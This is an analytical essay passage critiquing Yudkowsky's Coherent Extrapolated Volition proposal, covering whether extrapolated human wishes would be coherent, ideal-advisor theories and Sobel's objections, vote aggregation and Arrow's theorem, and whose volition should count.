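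A commenter called Marcello made nearly this criticism in 2008, while Yudkowsky was publishing a series of posts on the nature of morality. Marcello saw no particular reason to expect an extrapolation to be coherent, because a small accident, such as your mood when you hear an argument, could affect which arguments you come to trust. The order in which you hear the arguments is another such accident. A participant in the 2010 thread that collected criticisms of CEV recommended Marcello's criticism to other readers.

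Yudkowsky had allowed for this in *The Meaning of Right* (2008), which describes his present values as an approximation to the morality he would have if he heard all the arguments, "to whatever extent such an extrapolation is coherent". He told Marcello that a Friendly AI should act where there is coherence and not otherwise. This would stop the AI from treating Fred's passing mood as his deepest wish. How much it would leave for the AI to do depends on psychology. If Fred's mood and the order in which he hears the arguments affect only his marginal preferences, most of his wishes will appear in every version of him. If they affect his basic outlook, the versions may share little beyond wishes he already has, such as not wanting the solar system full of paperclips.

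### Wiser by whose standard?

To find out what a wiser Fred would want, the AI has to know which changes would make him wiser. Participants in the 2010 thread met this problem when discussing people who don't think preventing death is important. One said he would send such a person to LessWrong to learn to reason well, and then ask again. Another replied that someone else would send the same person to church, and that an AI with no judgement of its own would have to work out which of these makes people wiser. A participant then suggested letting the person try both, and could not imagine that anyone who had fully understood both would recommend the church, though a priest would presumably expect the opposite.

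If the programmers supply the standard of wisdom, they put their own values into a procedure they designed to find out other people's. Taking the standard from Fred instead would mean relying on the judgement the AI is trying to improve.

Yudkowsky leaves the question to Fred, the person in his example. The AI asks whether Fred wants a particular desire to count before it asks what Fred wants overall, and it should proceed "by firm steps" from the present Fred. It makes a change that Fred would accept, asks the slightly wiser Fred about the next change, and continues from there. It never compares him with a wise man invented by the programmers.

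In *The Meaning of Right*, Yudkowsky argues that people can legitimately use their own values to judge their values, because they can only examine them with the minds they have. Somebody who feels disgust at interracial marriage can weigh the feeling against his other moral convictions, for example that a marriage between consenting people hurts nobody, and can reject the disgust without an outside standard. Yudkowsky accepts a change of mind if it comes from arguments that would sway him, but he does not accept every change. If someone slipped him a pill that made him want to kill people, he says, it still would not be right to kill them.

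I think this answers the charge that the procedure can't get started, since all reflection begins from values we already have, and few people conclude that reflection is pointless. But it doesn't show that the procedure can lead to only one result. In the hunting example, Fred would accept either lesson first, and he would end up with opposite wishes depending on which it was.

A series of acceptable steps can also end far from where it began. Goertzel saw something like this in experiments with PLN, a probabilistic reasoning system. He started with an inconsistent set of beliefs and repeatedly replaced one belief with another that fitted the rest better. Sometimes the result was very different from the original set, even though a consistent set existed quite close to the original. He concedes that this isn't the same as CEV, and beliefs in a program are a poor stand-in for a person's values.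 But the experiments are still a reason not to assume that small, sensible steps lead somewhere nearby.

Yudkowsky wrote that different starting definitions of volition might all lead to the same final definition, or might lead to different ones, each satisfactory by its own standard. The AI could survey the final definitions to see whether one was obviously best. That might work if one did stand out. In a close call, the AI would need an extrapolated person to judge, and that person's opinion could depend on which definition the AI had used to extrapolate him.

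### The philosophers' ideal advisor

Philosophers had been arguing for decades about a very similar idea, as a theory of what is good for a person. Loeb (1995) traces it to two intuitions: that a person's good must be connected with what motivates her, and that her motivations improve when she is fully informed. Connie Rosati (1995) named theories of this type "Ideal Advisor" theories. Henry Sidgwick had suggested them, and John Rawls, Richard Brandt and Railton had developed them. The Institute knew about these theories, and Muehlhauser and Louie Helm (2012) recommended "ideal preference" theories as a promising approach to machine ethics.

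Rosati rejected these theories for two reasons, which Kurt Norlin (1995) sets out in a review of her article. The first is that a person's good must connect with what she cares about, and her advisor's wishes might not. Suppose someone likes to tell her friends about their faults. Her advisor needs empathy to understand how uncomfortable this makes them, but if the person herself has none, she may not care what an empathetic version of her would want. Norlin compares her to someone who hates chocolate, who has no reason to order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary chocolate-loving self wants her to.

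The hunter has the same problem with the mathematician. In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* (1997), Gerald Beaulieu replies that a person's motivations include her ideals about what kind of person to be. This reply works for Fred, who already hopes to stop hating, so the opinion of a Fred without hatred matters to him now. It doesn't work for someone who lacks empathy and has no wish to acquire it. An AI could still predict what she would want if she had empathy, but that would hardly be a prediction of *her* volition.

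Rosati's second argument is that an ideal advisor may be impossible. Choosing peach ice cream over licorice doesn't change your tastes, but choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of "resolute obtuseness" means choosing which sensibilities to develop and which to stifle. To appreciate both lives fully, the advisor would have to be so changeable that it had no personality of its own on which to base a preference.

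Norlin replies that Rosati has shown only that such an advisor is hard to imagine. He also points out that both arguments are aimed at *full* information, so Rosati might accept a theory in which the person knows everything she is capable of knowing. This would be a sensible retreat for CEV too, but Yudkowsky would have to give up extending the extrapolation to people with more neurons, because it is hard to say what Fred is capable of knowing if the AI can enlarge his brain.

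### Sobel's objections and the parliament

David Sobel's *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) called the full-information approach "unworkable". Muehlhauser and Williamson take four objections from Sobel and ask whether each applies to "Personal CEV", the extrapolation of one individual. They point out that philosophers such as Railton are trying to define what is good for a person, so their theory has to be right in every case. Personal CEV is a way for an AI to find out what is good for a person, and it can be useful even if sometimes wrong.

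"Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV" tests the objections on a model inspired by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In the model, an AI simulates many versions of a person called Fred, starting from different times in his life and developing along different paths. The AI appoints some of these versions to a parliament, where they vote and trade with one another.

Sobel's first objection is that there are too many voices. Fred's outlook changes over his life, so there is an informed version of him for every moment, and these versions may disagree. Listening to only one would be arbitrary, but to combine them the AI has to compare the strength of one version's preferences with another's. Muehlhauser and Williamson answer that a parliament can combine them. In a comment on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, Yudkowsky calls the parliament the best model yet offered and says there are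 only as many voices as the available hardware can model.

Another commenter asked why a parliament should be acceptable within one person when nobody regards it as the final solution to disputes between people. This objection seems serious to me. Of the ten Freds in the earlier example, seven slightly prefer to marry Susie and three are strongly against it. Under simple voting, Fred marries her. If the three can gain votes by giving way on other matters, he may well stay single. A parliament will reach a decision under either set of rules, so its decision is weak evidence that Fred had a definite wish for it to discover.

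Sobel's next two objections start from the claim that you can't judge some lives without living them, and that living one may bias your experience of another. The most plausible way for an ideal Fred to compare all these lives is then to live each one, forget it before starting the next, and get all the memories back at the end. Sobel objects that remembering a life from a very different point of view may be so unlike living it that Fred still can't judge it. He adds that the process might drive Fred insane.

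Muehlhauser and Williamson reply that each member of the parliament lives only one life, so none needs Sobel's amnesia. They admit that, as a result, no member can compare its own life with all the others, which is the comparison the amnesia was supposed to make possible.

A better reply is to dispute Sobel's premises. In *Against utilitarianism*, the LessWrong writer gwern, whom Muehlhauser had asked to research Sobel's paper, says the key premise is that the ideal judge must never err. He replies that a judge following any moral theory might err in some constructed case, so this demand would count against every moral theory. He also cites Anton Tupa, who doubted in a 2006 thesis that evaluating a life requires knowing what it feels like. Yudkowsky goes further and questions whether the person living a life is the right judge of it. He says that an Eliezer addicted to heroin would think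 heroin was a great idea, but that this should not count as a reason to give him heroin. He wants his current values to judge the experiences he might have.

These replies are convincing against the amnesia model, but the heroin example raises another difficulty. Yudkowsky's 2004 essay also asks the AI to look for present practices that will one day horrify people as slavery does now. A slaveholder in 1800 might have viewed becoming an abolitionist much as Yudkowsky views addiction. The AI needs a way to tell education from addiction, because it may never discover that the slaveholder is wrong if it relies on his current values, and it has no reason to refuse the heroin if it relies on whatever he would value after a new experience. Yudkowsky concedes that he has moved Sobel's objection into the problem of how to construct a volition more than he has answered it.

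Sobel's last worry is that an ideal Fred, used to a perfect existence, might think the real Fred so limited that he would be better off dead. People might judge their own lives this way after a severe brain injury, because they compare their lives now with their lives before. Muehlhauser and Williamson admit that their parliament may not avoid this problem.

Yudkowsky has a better answer. He attributes the advisor's gloom to a human tendency to judge outcomes as gains or losses from one's current position, and to feel losses about 2 to 2.5 times as strongly as equal gains. In laboratories, such judgements lead people into circular preferences, which the AI would have to replace with consistent ones anyway. An advisor who had an accurate model of Fred and no longer thought in gains and losses would see that small improvements in Fred's life are large and joyful for Fred. I find this persuasive,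 although there may be more than one way to make circular preferences consistent.

The parliament also needs a way to select its members. Muehlhauser and Williamson worry that if most of Fred's possible lives would drive him insane, a random selection might produce an insane majority. Somebody would then have to decide which versions of Fred are sane enough to be included, which again raises the question of whose standard to use.

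### What is the AI trying to estimate?

Muehlhauser and Williamson defend personal CEV by saying that it only has to estimate what is good for Fred. But an estimate can be wrong only if there is something for it to be wrong about. A commenter on *Against utilitarianism* quotes a 2005 argument by the philosopher David Enoch. We make sure that a watch has good batteries because it is supposed to track the time, which does not depend on the watch. If the time were whatever the watch showed, we would have no such reason to look after it. Similarly, improving Fred's judgement makes sense if the improved Fred is tracking some independent truth about his good. If his good is just whatever the improved Fred says it is, it is unclear why we should improve him at all, or why in one direction rather than another.

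The question has a good answer when the extrapolation is short. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives the example of a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart but doesn't know that they are incompatible. Correcting her beliefs would show her that the marriage would fail by her own standards. In a long extrapolation, a person's standards change along with their beliefs. Yudkowsky's candidate for the independent truth is a huge computation that includes all the arguments that would sway a person if he heard them. But if Marcello is right, which arguments would sway Fred depends partly on his mood and on what he heard first.

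Yudkowsky compares the problem to programming a computer to play chess. Telling the computer to make "good moves" is useless. The programmer has to define a winning position exactly, and can then work on approximating perfect play, even if no computer could ever calculate it. But the rules of chess determine which positions win, regardless of how the computer searches for them. Nobody has written a corresponding rule for what Fred would want if he were wiser, and each way of extrapolating him may amount to a different rule.

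The idea of an extrapolated wish can still be meaningful even if it doesn't settle every case. Another commenter on *Against utilitarianism* compares it with baldness, which we can define well enough without classifying every head. If some informed versions of a person recommend one life and some recommend another, perhaps neither life is better for him. Under any reasonable extrapolation, Fred wants the glass of water and not the glass of bleach. About Susie, there may be no fact except that some future Freds would marry her and others would not. A philosopher can leave the question open, but an AI that has to decide needs a rule for choosing among the Freds, and its programmers would supply the first one.

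## Would humanity's extrapolated wishes agree?

Even if the AI had one settled way of extrapolating people, and it gave everyone on Earth a definite set of wishes, CEV would still require many of those wishes to agree, because the AI acts only where they do. The agreement does not have to be unanimous.

Similar values are neither necessary nor sufficient for people's wishes to agree. Two hunters who both want to be chief have the same ambition, but only one can achieve it. Even they may have a way out, since the economist David Friedman argues that Fred's status can be higher than Steve's while Steve's is higher than Fred's, presumably because the two rank people differently. Someone who loves music and someone who loves silence have different tastes, but the AI could please both by housing them far apart. Distance doesn't help when people care about what happens out of their sight. If Susie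 wants above all for nobody to be tortured, giving the torturers their own continent would not satisfy her.

### Why the wishes might agree

Readers often asked how the AI would force people's wishes to cohere. Yudkowsky answers that it wouldn't, but that each condition in the definition should remove some disagreements. Two villages may be at war because each believes the other poisoned its well, and if nobody poisoned anything, knowing more would end the quarrel. Thinking faster helps people who want the same result but have found only clumsy ways to get it. Some conflicts come from impulses, such as spite, that would matter less if people were more like the people they wish they were. People also have some wishes they would not want the AI to count.

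Yudkowsky applied the same reasoning to a harder case in *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* (2008), a reply to the philosopher Richard Chappell. Bob says that abortion is wrong and Sally says it isn't. Chappell objected that if Bob only means "my morality forbids it", Sally isn't contradicting him. Yudkowsky replied that Bob can be mistaken about what his own morality forbids. For example, Bob may wrongly believe that fetuses are aware of the outside world, or he may define a person by "the beginning of life" only because he is confused about consciousness. He may also have rejected his Christian upbringing as a guide to morals without noticing that it still affects how he weighs the arguments.

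In Yudkowsky's version of the dispute, Bob and Sally each expect that most people would come to agree with them after hearing the same facts and arguments. They decide to assume that they are talking about the same thing until somebody shows otherwise. This assumption is sensible in a conversation, since the alternative is to stop talking. It is weaker support for CEV, because at most one of them, and possibly neither, is right about what most people would conclude.

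Yudkowsky also argues in the 2004 essay that mutual hatreds would cancel out. His examples are Israelis and Palestinians, Catholics and Protestants in Belfast, and India and Pakistan. He writes that Gandhi and Martin Luther King, by contrast, love everyone, so their wishes add up "like the photons in a laser."

In a hypothetical population of 100 people, for example, 45 belong to group A and want A to flourish and B to suffer. Another 45 belong to group B and want the reverse. The other 10 want both groups to flourish. If every wish counts equally, each group's flourishing gets 55 votes in favour and 45 against, so the 10 people who want both to flourish decide the outcome.

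But this depends on the two groups being the same size, and India, for example, has several times as many people as Pakistan. If 60 people are in A, 30 are in B and 10 love everyone, a majority of 40 favours A's flourishing and a majority of 20 opposes B's. The cancellation also fails for a small group that nearly everyone dislikes, because nearly all the hatred is directed at that group. Yudkowsky could reply that most people would disown their hatred on reflection, leaving the AI little of it to count. But the cancellation argument is needed only if he is wrong about that, and then it often won't work.

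Yudkowsky thinks that most people wish to be better than they are and that this wish looks culturally universal, but he calls his own reasoning on this point "worthless". He observes that half of all people are below average and that history books seldom record their views. He takes seriously the possibility that only 20% of people care about niceness, in which case humanity would form two coherent blocs instead of one. The essay also says that humanity's moral ideas have improved greatly over the last few thousand years. This may be true, but people in any period tend to see the past as a path towards their own opinions. Societies that had little contact with one another and still changed in the same direction would be better evidence, but the essay doesn't look for any.

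A LessWrong commenter later suggested a useful test for anyone confident about convergence, which is whether they expect the extrapolation to overturn as many of their own important values as other people's. People who expect agreement usually expect everyone else's values to move towards theirs, and if so, they may just be predicting that they will win the argument. Yudkowsky does better than most on this test, since he says something about humanity's future is guaranteed to horrify the people of today.

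### Disputes that facts may not settle

One participant in the 2010 LessWrong thread listed what seemed to be humanity's biggest disagreements. Some were about the state, such as who should pay taxes, how generous welfare should be and whether a region may break away. Others were about abortion, slavery, and how women should dress and whether they should have jobs. The participant thought extrapolation could resolve none of them. It might resolve religious disputes, but only for believers who care about getting to heaven. Believers who have come to hold their religion's values for their own sake would keep those values after they stopped believing.

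The list is too pessimistic about agreement on slavery. Slavery's defenders made many false claims about the people they enslaved, and hardly anybody now defends it in public. Taxes are a better example of a disagreement that might last, and knowing more may even make it worse. People who don't know how a tax would affect them may accept a compromise. Once they know exactly who gains and loses, and how much, some of them will want to reopen it. Becoming kinder might solve that problem, but the agreement would then come from kindness rather than knowledge.

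The comments on *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* include a small example of a moral disagreement that facts did not settle. One commenter avoided steak because cows might be able to feel pain and fear death, and asked whether brain scans or experiments on cattle could bring the two sides to agree. Another said no, because he accepted that cows can feel pain and fear death and still thought eating steak was a good idea. He had not spent decades reflecting on it, so his view is hardly an extrapolated wish, but he gave no sign that more information would change it.

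### The psychopath

Another LessWrong commenter went much further and claimed that no value would be shared by everyone in the world, however intelligent and well informed people became. The commenter feared that CEV would include a wish for many of the commenter's friends to be dead, because many people now want people like those friends dead. Someone replied that the people who want this might be relying on a mistaken belief in a god. The commenter answered that extrapolation might lead them to want to bring the god into existence rather than give him up.

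The commenter then argued that if people's extrapolated values are all the same, the AI only needs to extrapolate one person, chosen at random. If they are irreconcilable, it must either do nothing or impose the majority's values on everyone else. Another participant pointed out that values can overlap without being identical. Suppose Fred wants to end famine and keep the hunt, while Susie wants to end famine and ban the hunt. An AI that extrapolated only one of them would keep or ban the hunt depending on whom it picked. Extrapolating both would give it a reason to end famine and leave the hunt alone.

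The commenter's main example was an intelligent, informed psychopath, whose values would stay utterly different from other people's. Yudkowsky had considered this case in 2008. He wrote that if he were told that brain damage had left him unable to care about others, and were offered a pill to repair it, he would take it. In his view, a psychopath who would do the same still shares a moral framework with everyone else. He conceded that some psychopaths might refuse however well they understood the choice, but he called this an extreme claim to make about any human being.

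Some of his readers thought he had this backwards. With 6.5 billion people alive, one wrote, the extreme claim is that none of them would refuse. Another suspected that many ordinary people would take a pill to become psychopaths if doing so had no social consequences. A third asked what evidence had convinced him that human minds are so alike, and whether he would tell a gay man that, fully informed, he would take a pill to change his orientation. This last question is the most awkward, because many people once called being gay a defect, and gay people often have no wish to change.

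Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, took up the same question in a later post there, *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad*. He argues that even a tiny amount of concern about suffering would be enough to stop someone with the resources of the whole cosmos from causing it. He doubts that anyone with an intact mind lacks that concern, and he has found little good evidence that some people simply enjoy hurting others. Critics replied that a person could cause suffering without enjoying cruelty. Someone indifferent to animals, for example, might fill planets with farms. A commenter on an opposing post, *many individual cevs are probably quite bad*, guesses that about 1% of people have more sadism than empathy when they aren't under pressure from others.

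That 1% is only a guess, but even if it is right, it weakens CEV less than the case of the psychopath seems to. It rules out unanimity, which Yudkowsky never required. If the other 99% all wanted to prevent torture, the 1% could balance them only if the AI gave each sadist's wish 99 times the weight of an ordinary person's. Habryka's view would not establish agreement either, because even if most people could put up with a world that someone else had chosen, they might still choose very different worlds.

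### Disagreement between futures

Hibbard points out that a prediction is a range of possible futures with different probabilities, and that humanity might not have a single volition that holds across all of them. Because the laws of physics aren't settled, he finds it hard to imagine a prediction in which the collective volition converges, however powerful the machine that makes it. He concludes that CEV will probably return nothing and have no real effect on the future.

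Yudkowsky agrees that extrapolation gives a range of possible futures, and his AI is supposed to look for an action that is good enough across them. Hibbard's conclusion therefore needs the further premise that few wishes are the same in most of those futures. Unsettled physics is weak support for that premise, because a new theory of gravity could change what people are able to do but is unlikely to change their wish to avoid famine.

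Hibbard's objection is stronger for matters that depend on choices people have not made yet. Suppose that in half of the possible futures everybody comes to want to live for ever, and in the other half everybody comes to think that a life should end. People agree within each future, so the AI can keep both options open and wait to see which future arrives. If instead people are evenly split in every future, waiting achieves nothing, because the disagreement will still be there. Yudkowsky's instruction to leave options open therefore deals fairly well with Hibbard's divergence between futures, but not with disagreement between people in the same future.

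### Counting strength as well as heads

When people do disagree, the AI has to weigh their wishes against one another. Yudkowsky suggests that a firm preference held by 10% of people could outweigh a muddled one held by 60%, but he gives no formula. The obvious formula multiplies the percentage of people who hold a preference by its strength. If the muddled preference has a strength of 0.1 and the firm one 0.9, the majority scores 60 × 0.1 = 6 and the minority 10 × 0.9 = 9, so the minority prevails.

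But if the muddled preference has a strength of 0.2, the majority scores 12 and wins. The minority wins only if each of its members cares more than six times as much as each member of the majority. To apply the rule, the AI needs a scale for comparing the strength of Fred's wish with that of Susie's, and the essay doesn't provide one.

Perhaps the AI could give everybody the same scale, on which each person's strongest wish counts as 1. Or it could give everybody the same total weight, so that people who care about many things have to divide it up. Both sound fair, but they can give opposite results. Suppose the 10% care only about the matter in dispute, while the 60% care equally about ten things, including that one. Under the first method, everyone's wish counts as 1 and the majority wins by 60 to 10. Under the second, which favors people who care about only one thing, each member of the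 majority gives the dispute a weight of only 0.1, and the minority wins by 10 to 6.

A complete scan of everyone's brain wouldn't settle which scale to use. It might show that Fred's neurons fire more than Susie's when he thinks about the hunt, but somebody would still have to decide whether neural firing measures the strength of a wish. The problem is harder because, in the essay, a wish can gain strength from "stronger emotions or more settled philosophy". A furious man and a calm philosopher may both have strong wishes in this sense, so the AI also needs a way to weigh emotional intensity against settled philosophy.

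If coherent extrapolated volition used only the order in which people rank the options, majority voting could still fail to settle on one. Suppose Fred, Steve and Susie must choose one way of life for their village. Fred ranks hunting first, then farming, then fishing; Steve ranks farming first, then fishing, then hunting; and Susie ranks fishing first, then hunting, then farming. Two of the three prefer hunting to farming, two prefer farming to fishing, and two prefer fishing to hunting, so whichever the village chooses, a majority wants to replace it.

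The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no rule for combining people's rankings into one consistent group ranking can meet four conditions: it handles every possible set of rankings, respects unanimous preferences, compares two options only by how people rank those two, and makes nobody a dictator. The theorem doesn't apply directly to CEV, because it covers rules that use rankings alone, and CEV could also count how strongly people feel. If one of three people would be miserable as a hunter or a fisherman and the other two hardly mind what they do, a rule that counts strength of feeling can choose farming. But applying that rule requires knowing that the first person's misery is greater than the others' mild annoyance. The economist Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that Arrow's impossibility returns if the rule measures how strongly each person feels only on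 that person's own private scale. Counting strength of feeling therefore gets the AI past Arrow's theorem only if the AI can compare it between people.

CEV can also avoid Arrow's theorem because Yudkowsky allows the AI to leave some options unranked, while Arrow requires a complete ranking. A rule that ranks one option above another only when nobody disagrees can satisfy all of Arrow's other conditions without comparing one person's feelings with another's. But a single psychopath who kept disagreeing could then leave almost all the options unranked.

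### If humanity wants nothing

Yudkowsky accepts that the AI may find nothing that humanity can be said to want. In that case, he writes, the programmers took their best shot at the question and this was the answer. Making the wishes cohere by changing the calculation would only answer some other question. (Ben Goertzel's later scheme treats consistency as one of the things to search for.)

He does allow a limited search before the AI gives up. It may try extrapolating people further, until their medium-distance wishes cohere without being vetoed by their more distant selves. If that fails, it may try one other order for carrying out the steps. It must accept the first result that is good enough and look only for coherence. A Last Judge then checks that the answer makes sense. This is a person who looks once at the predicted outcome and can only approve or stop it. If the search fails, the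 AI concludes that humankind doesn't seem to want anything.

The search should be small because each extra definition of "want" the AI tries is another chance to find agreement by accident. If, for illustration, each definition has a 5% chance of producing accidental agreement, and the accidents are independent, trying two definitions gives about a 10% chance of a false success, and trying fifty gives about 92%. Yudkowsky describes his search as testing one quantity and one yes-or-no choice. The quantity is how far to extrapolate, and the AI could try a great many distances, so the search could still be large.

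The programmers must also set the first threshold for how much agreement counts as success, because CEV needs one before it can run. A LessWrong commenter pointed out that if the AI requires too much agreement, a minority who think that death is good for people could stop it from curing ageing. If it requires too little, 99% of people could agree to kill the other 1% for fun.

Doing nothing isn't neutral either, because it leaves the decision to whoever already has power. Another commenter observed that an AI that stays out of a conflict between a minority and its persecutors favours the minority if the minority can defend itself, and the persecutors if it is helpless.

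A proposal that may return nothing can still be a plan, just as a doctor who orders a test has a plan if she knows what to do when it finds nothing. If humanity's wishes don't cohere at all, Yudkowsky would try one of his fallbacks, such as the idealised generic human, and he adds that "Applied Theology is still a definite option". These would be different proposals and would need their own defence, so CEV itself would do little more than show that humanity's wishes don't cohere.

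A complete failure to agree is probably not the most likely result. Yudkowsky guesses that people's wishes are more likely to converge where the need is more obvious, and it is hard to believe that most people, if better informed, would be content to let someone destroy the Earth. One participant in the 2010 thread expected people's wishes to cohere on roughly protecting humanity from extinction and otherwise leaving it alone. An AI that did only that would be very valuable. But people who all want to survive can still disagree about what should replace CEV, and CEV was designed mainly to answer that question.

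## Whose volition counts?

If CEV's main purpose is to decide what replaces it, it matters a great deal whose wishes the AI extrapolates in the first round. Yudkowsky would start with every human being alive at the time and give each an equal vote, including the programmers, whom he calls "ordinary shmucks". A strong, clear wish would still count for more than a vague one.

Yudkowsky leaves future people out of the first round, although he hopes there will be trillions of them or more, because the six billion people alive in 2004 "carry the seed complexity" from which later values will grow. He thinks those six billion have the right to make at least some of the key decisions, and that later generations can rethink them.

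In a comment on his own post *Hacking the CEV for Fun and Profit*, the LessWrong writer Wei Dai attributed two motives to Yudkowsky for including everyone. It is fair, and humanity's extrapolated volition is more likely than Yudkowsky's own to lead to a good outcome. Wei Dai found neither convincing. He was also struck that Yudkowsky opposed giving some people's volitions more weight than others', even as a concession to the major powers.

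### Dennis and the al-Qaeda programmers

Yudkowsky considers an imaginary man, Dennis, who thinks it would be fair for him to own the world outright and so objects that CEV is unfair. Yudkowsky asks his readers whether they, as third parties, want him to listen to Dennis. They can't tell him to give the world to them, because he will delete each reader's own name from that reader's advice before he looks at it. Even a completely selfish reader then does best to tell him to ignore claims like Dennis's. Yudkowsky adds that he has never heard anyone make this objection on their own behalf, only on behalf of someone imaginary like Dennis.

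Deleting names rules out policies that favor Dennis by name, but it still allows many policies that exclude large numbers of people. "Extrapolate only people over forty" and "pick one person at random and extrapolate her" contain no names. A selfish adviser could also find a description that fits only himself, such as "the oldest stamp collector in Ohio". Yudkowsky would presumably delete that too, but he gives no test for whether a description is a disguised name.

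Yudkowsky makes his second argument in a section of the essay that Hibbard called "confused", in reply to people who ask what happens if al-Qaeda programmers write an AI. He expects that real terrorists would fail at the technical problem, but he supposes for the sake of argument that these are brilliant enough to solve it and cautious enough to fear their own mistakes. They still want to destroy Israel and the United States and to subordinate women to men, but they don't want future Muslim scholars to look at their AI and scream in horror.

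One of the terrorists asks what advice would stop even an atheistic American Jew from ruining the future of Islam if he were writing a superintelligence. A colleague suggests telling him to study the Qur'an and follow it. The others object that he would never take this advice, and that he might misinterpret the book if he did. They need advice general enough to rescue people from mistakes they don't know they are making. The best way to persuade him would be to point out that he would want them to follow the same advice, so they resolve to follow it themselves.

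Yudkowsky asks what he would tell the terrorists to do if they honestly wanted to avoid a disaster, and he follows the same advice himself. He thinks they would tell him to extrapolate a wiser Eliezer instead of trusting his present self. They would still fear that his errors went too deep, so they would ask him to include the whole world, since they couldn't get him to include only Muslims. Because only a quarter of the world is Muslim, they would also ask him to extrapolate to medium distance, which they believe is far enough for everyone to recognize the truth of Islam.

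This argument gives Yudkowsky a reason to include his enemies, which Dennis's case did not, but it doesn't give him a reason to include everyone. He and the terrorists could agree to extrapolate only the volitions of Muslims and Americans, which would leave out nearly all the world's Hindus. To include the Hindus, he has to imagine a Hindu programmer as well, and then one from every other group that might build an AI. Infants can't build one, so he needs another reason to include them, such as that they matter morally.

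The agreement also holds only while each side expects to like the result. The terrorists accept a vote for everyone because they think wiser people would become Muslims, and Yudkowsky accepts it because he thinks they wouldn't. He seems to be aware of this, since he wants the terrorists to set up many safeguards if they need a Last Judge to look at the outcome in advance. He doesn't want them to discover that "we'll all end up as atheists" and be tempted to meddle.

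*In favour of a selective CEV initial dynamic*, posted on LessWrong in 2011 by a user called Phlebas, argues against extrapolating all of humanity. Phlebas would rather the Singularity Institute extrapolated a well-chosen group, but would rather al-Qaeda extrapolated everyone than a group of fanatics. The terrorists have the opposite preferences, ranking their own group first and Phlebas's last, so both sides rank including everyone second. That makes it a natural compromise, but a project doesn't need one if it expects to finish first.

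Yudkowsky answers that a determined altruist can always find a way to cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, doubts this. In *CEV: a utilitarian critique*, he says he can "almost guarantee" that if he started working towards CEV, the other people trying to shape the future would not suddenly join him.

A commenter on Tomasik's post gives a more practical reason to include everyone. If each project excludes people whose values it dislikes, everyone has much more to lose by coming second, and careful work may turn into a race. The commenter thinks mistakes made in that race would matter far more than almost any slight difference in values. This is probably the best argument for Yudkowsky's default, but it only supports including people who can join the race or have friends who can.

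### A wiser few

Samantha Atkins asked what happens if only a few people have the most desirable volition, and thought most people might want the same thing once they became wise enough. Yudkowsky replied that CEV should then find it, because the AI is trying to estimate what people would want if they were wiser. If the AI looked for the "most desirable" volition directly, it would have to get its idea of what is desirable from somebody.

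Yudkowsky accepts that humanity's extrapolated volition might choose to give wiser and kinder people more weight, though he strongly dislikes the idea. A majority of the extrapolated volitions would first have to decide how to judge wisdom and kindness. He would not let people nominate themselves. He says that programmers who wrote the criteria would be "taking over the world by proxy". If humanity's best people weren't good enough, the AI would need to extrapolate them further, and he asks why it couldn't then do the same for everyone.

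The programmers already have some power over the outcome, since they write the first procedure for making people wiser. They would have more if they also chose whose volition to extrapolate. A bad procedure might misjudge everybody, but a bad choice of people would also leave most of humanity with no say in correcting the mistake.

Yudkowsky's reply to Atkins assumes that the procedure is good enough to lead ordinary people to the rare vision. Phlebas wants a safeguard in case it isn't, and suggests starting with people whose values are already refined. Phlebas gives the example of Nobel Prize winners, perhaps excluding Peace Prize winners, because Phlebas thinks many people would choose that group independently.

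Some of Phlebas's reasons for preferring a small group are practical. Scanning seven billion brains may still be unaffordable when the AI is ready, and some people will refuse. If CEV then shut itself down, few governments would want to repeat the process. A small group of similar people would also have fewer conflicting wishes, so the AI would be more likely to reach an answer. Other reasons concern what that answer would be. Phlebas fears that most people might not turn out to be kind, or that humanity as a whole might choose something ignoble, such as filling the universe with "orgasmium", which exists only to feel pleasure. Compared with these dangers, Phlebas considers the unfairness of leaving people out "a drop in the ocean".

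One commenter replied that Nobel laureates are mostly just cleverer than other people, and that CEV is already based on what people would want if they were cleverer. They saw no reason to think that great scientists are especially good people. The Pope and the Dalai Lama are more obvious choices for a famous moral authority, but most participants who discussed them didn't want to build the future on either. Another commenter worried about relying on people who are so alike and have "unusually large egos".

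A lottery would meet most of the practical objections without asking anyone to judge who is wise. From a random sample of 10,000 people, the AI could usually estimate how much of humanity agreed on something to within about one percentage point, but the sample could miss small groups. A people of 700,000, or one in every 10,000 humans, would have about a 37% chance of being left out entirely. Counting everyone would also give them very little weight, but the AI would at least have information about what they wanted.

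A participant in the same thread proposed leaving out only "psychopaths, suicidal fanatics and jerks". Someone objected that one person's suicidal fanatic may be another's hero, then called the participant a jerk to show where this approach leads. The participant reasonably replied that leaving someone out doesn't mean ignoring him, because the people who remain may care about what happens to him. But the excluded person would then depend entirely on their goodwill. The participant also admitted that he would prefer an AI that extrapolated only his own volition. He supported including others so that he could cooperate with people whose wishes were not too different from his own.

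### Infants, chimpanzees and wild animals

Yudkowsky's six billion people include infants, people with brain damage and people with Alzheimer's disease. He discusses them when explaining why the AI should not extrapolate each person separately and give everyone their own wish. According to Yudkowsky, a six-month-old's mind contains no plan to become an adult, and that plan comes only from the infant's genes and parents. If the AI extrapolated the infant alone, it might therefore produce an enormously capable "super-infant" instead of an adult human. People with severe brain damage might similarly lack the wish to be "rescued" in the sense that other people would understand the word.

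He thinks humanity might decide to define a range of acceptable minds and require any mind outside it to grow into it first, much as a six-year-old has to become an adult before making certain decisions. He isn't sure that would be right, and he imagines a later civilisation asking what is wrong with super-infants. In practice, other people's wishes would determine what happens to the infant, because its own vote means little until somebody chooses which adult to extrapolate it into. The essay doesn't settle whether, for someone with Alzheimer's, the AI should start from her mind as it is now or as it was before she became ill.

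Yudkowsky gives chimpanzees no vote in the first round, but would let the extrapolated majority decide whether to "extend citizenship" to them in the next. He lists keeping chimpanzees in cages among the ordinary practices that people might one day regard as a crime, so he thinks humans may come to protect them, but their protection would depend on what humans come to want.

Tomasik objects that any choice of which minds to include is arbitrary. If the AI includes living humans, he asks, why not animals, the dead, or people who might have been born but weren't? Whoever decides has already put their own values into the procedure. He is especially concerned about wild animal suffering, which could increase enormously if people spread life to other planets. He does not want the AI to count the wishes of people who would spread life regardless of the suffering involved, or of those who want to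 keep nature free from human interference.

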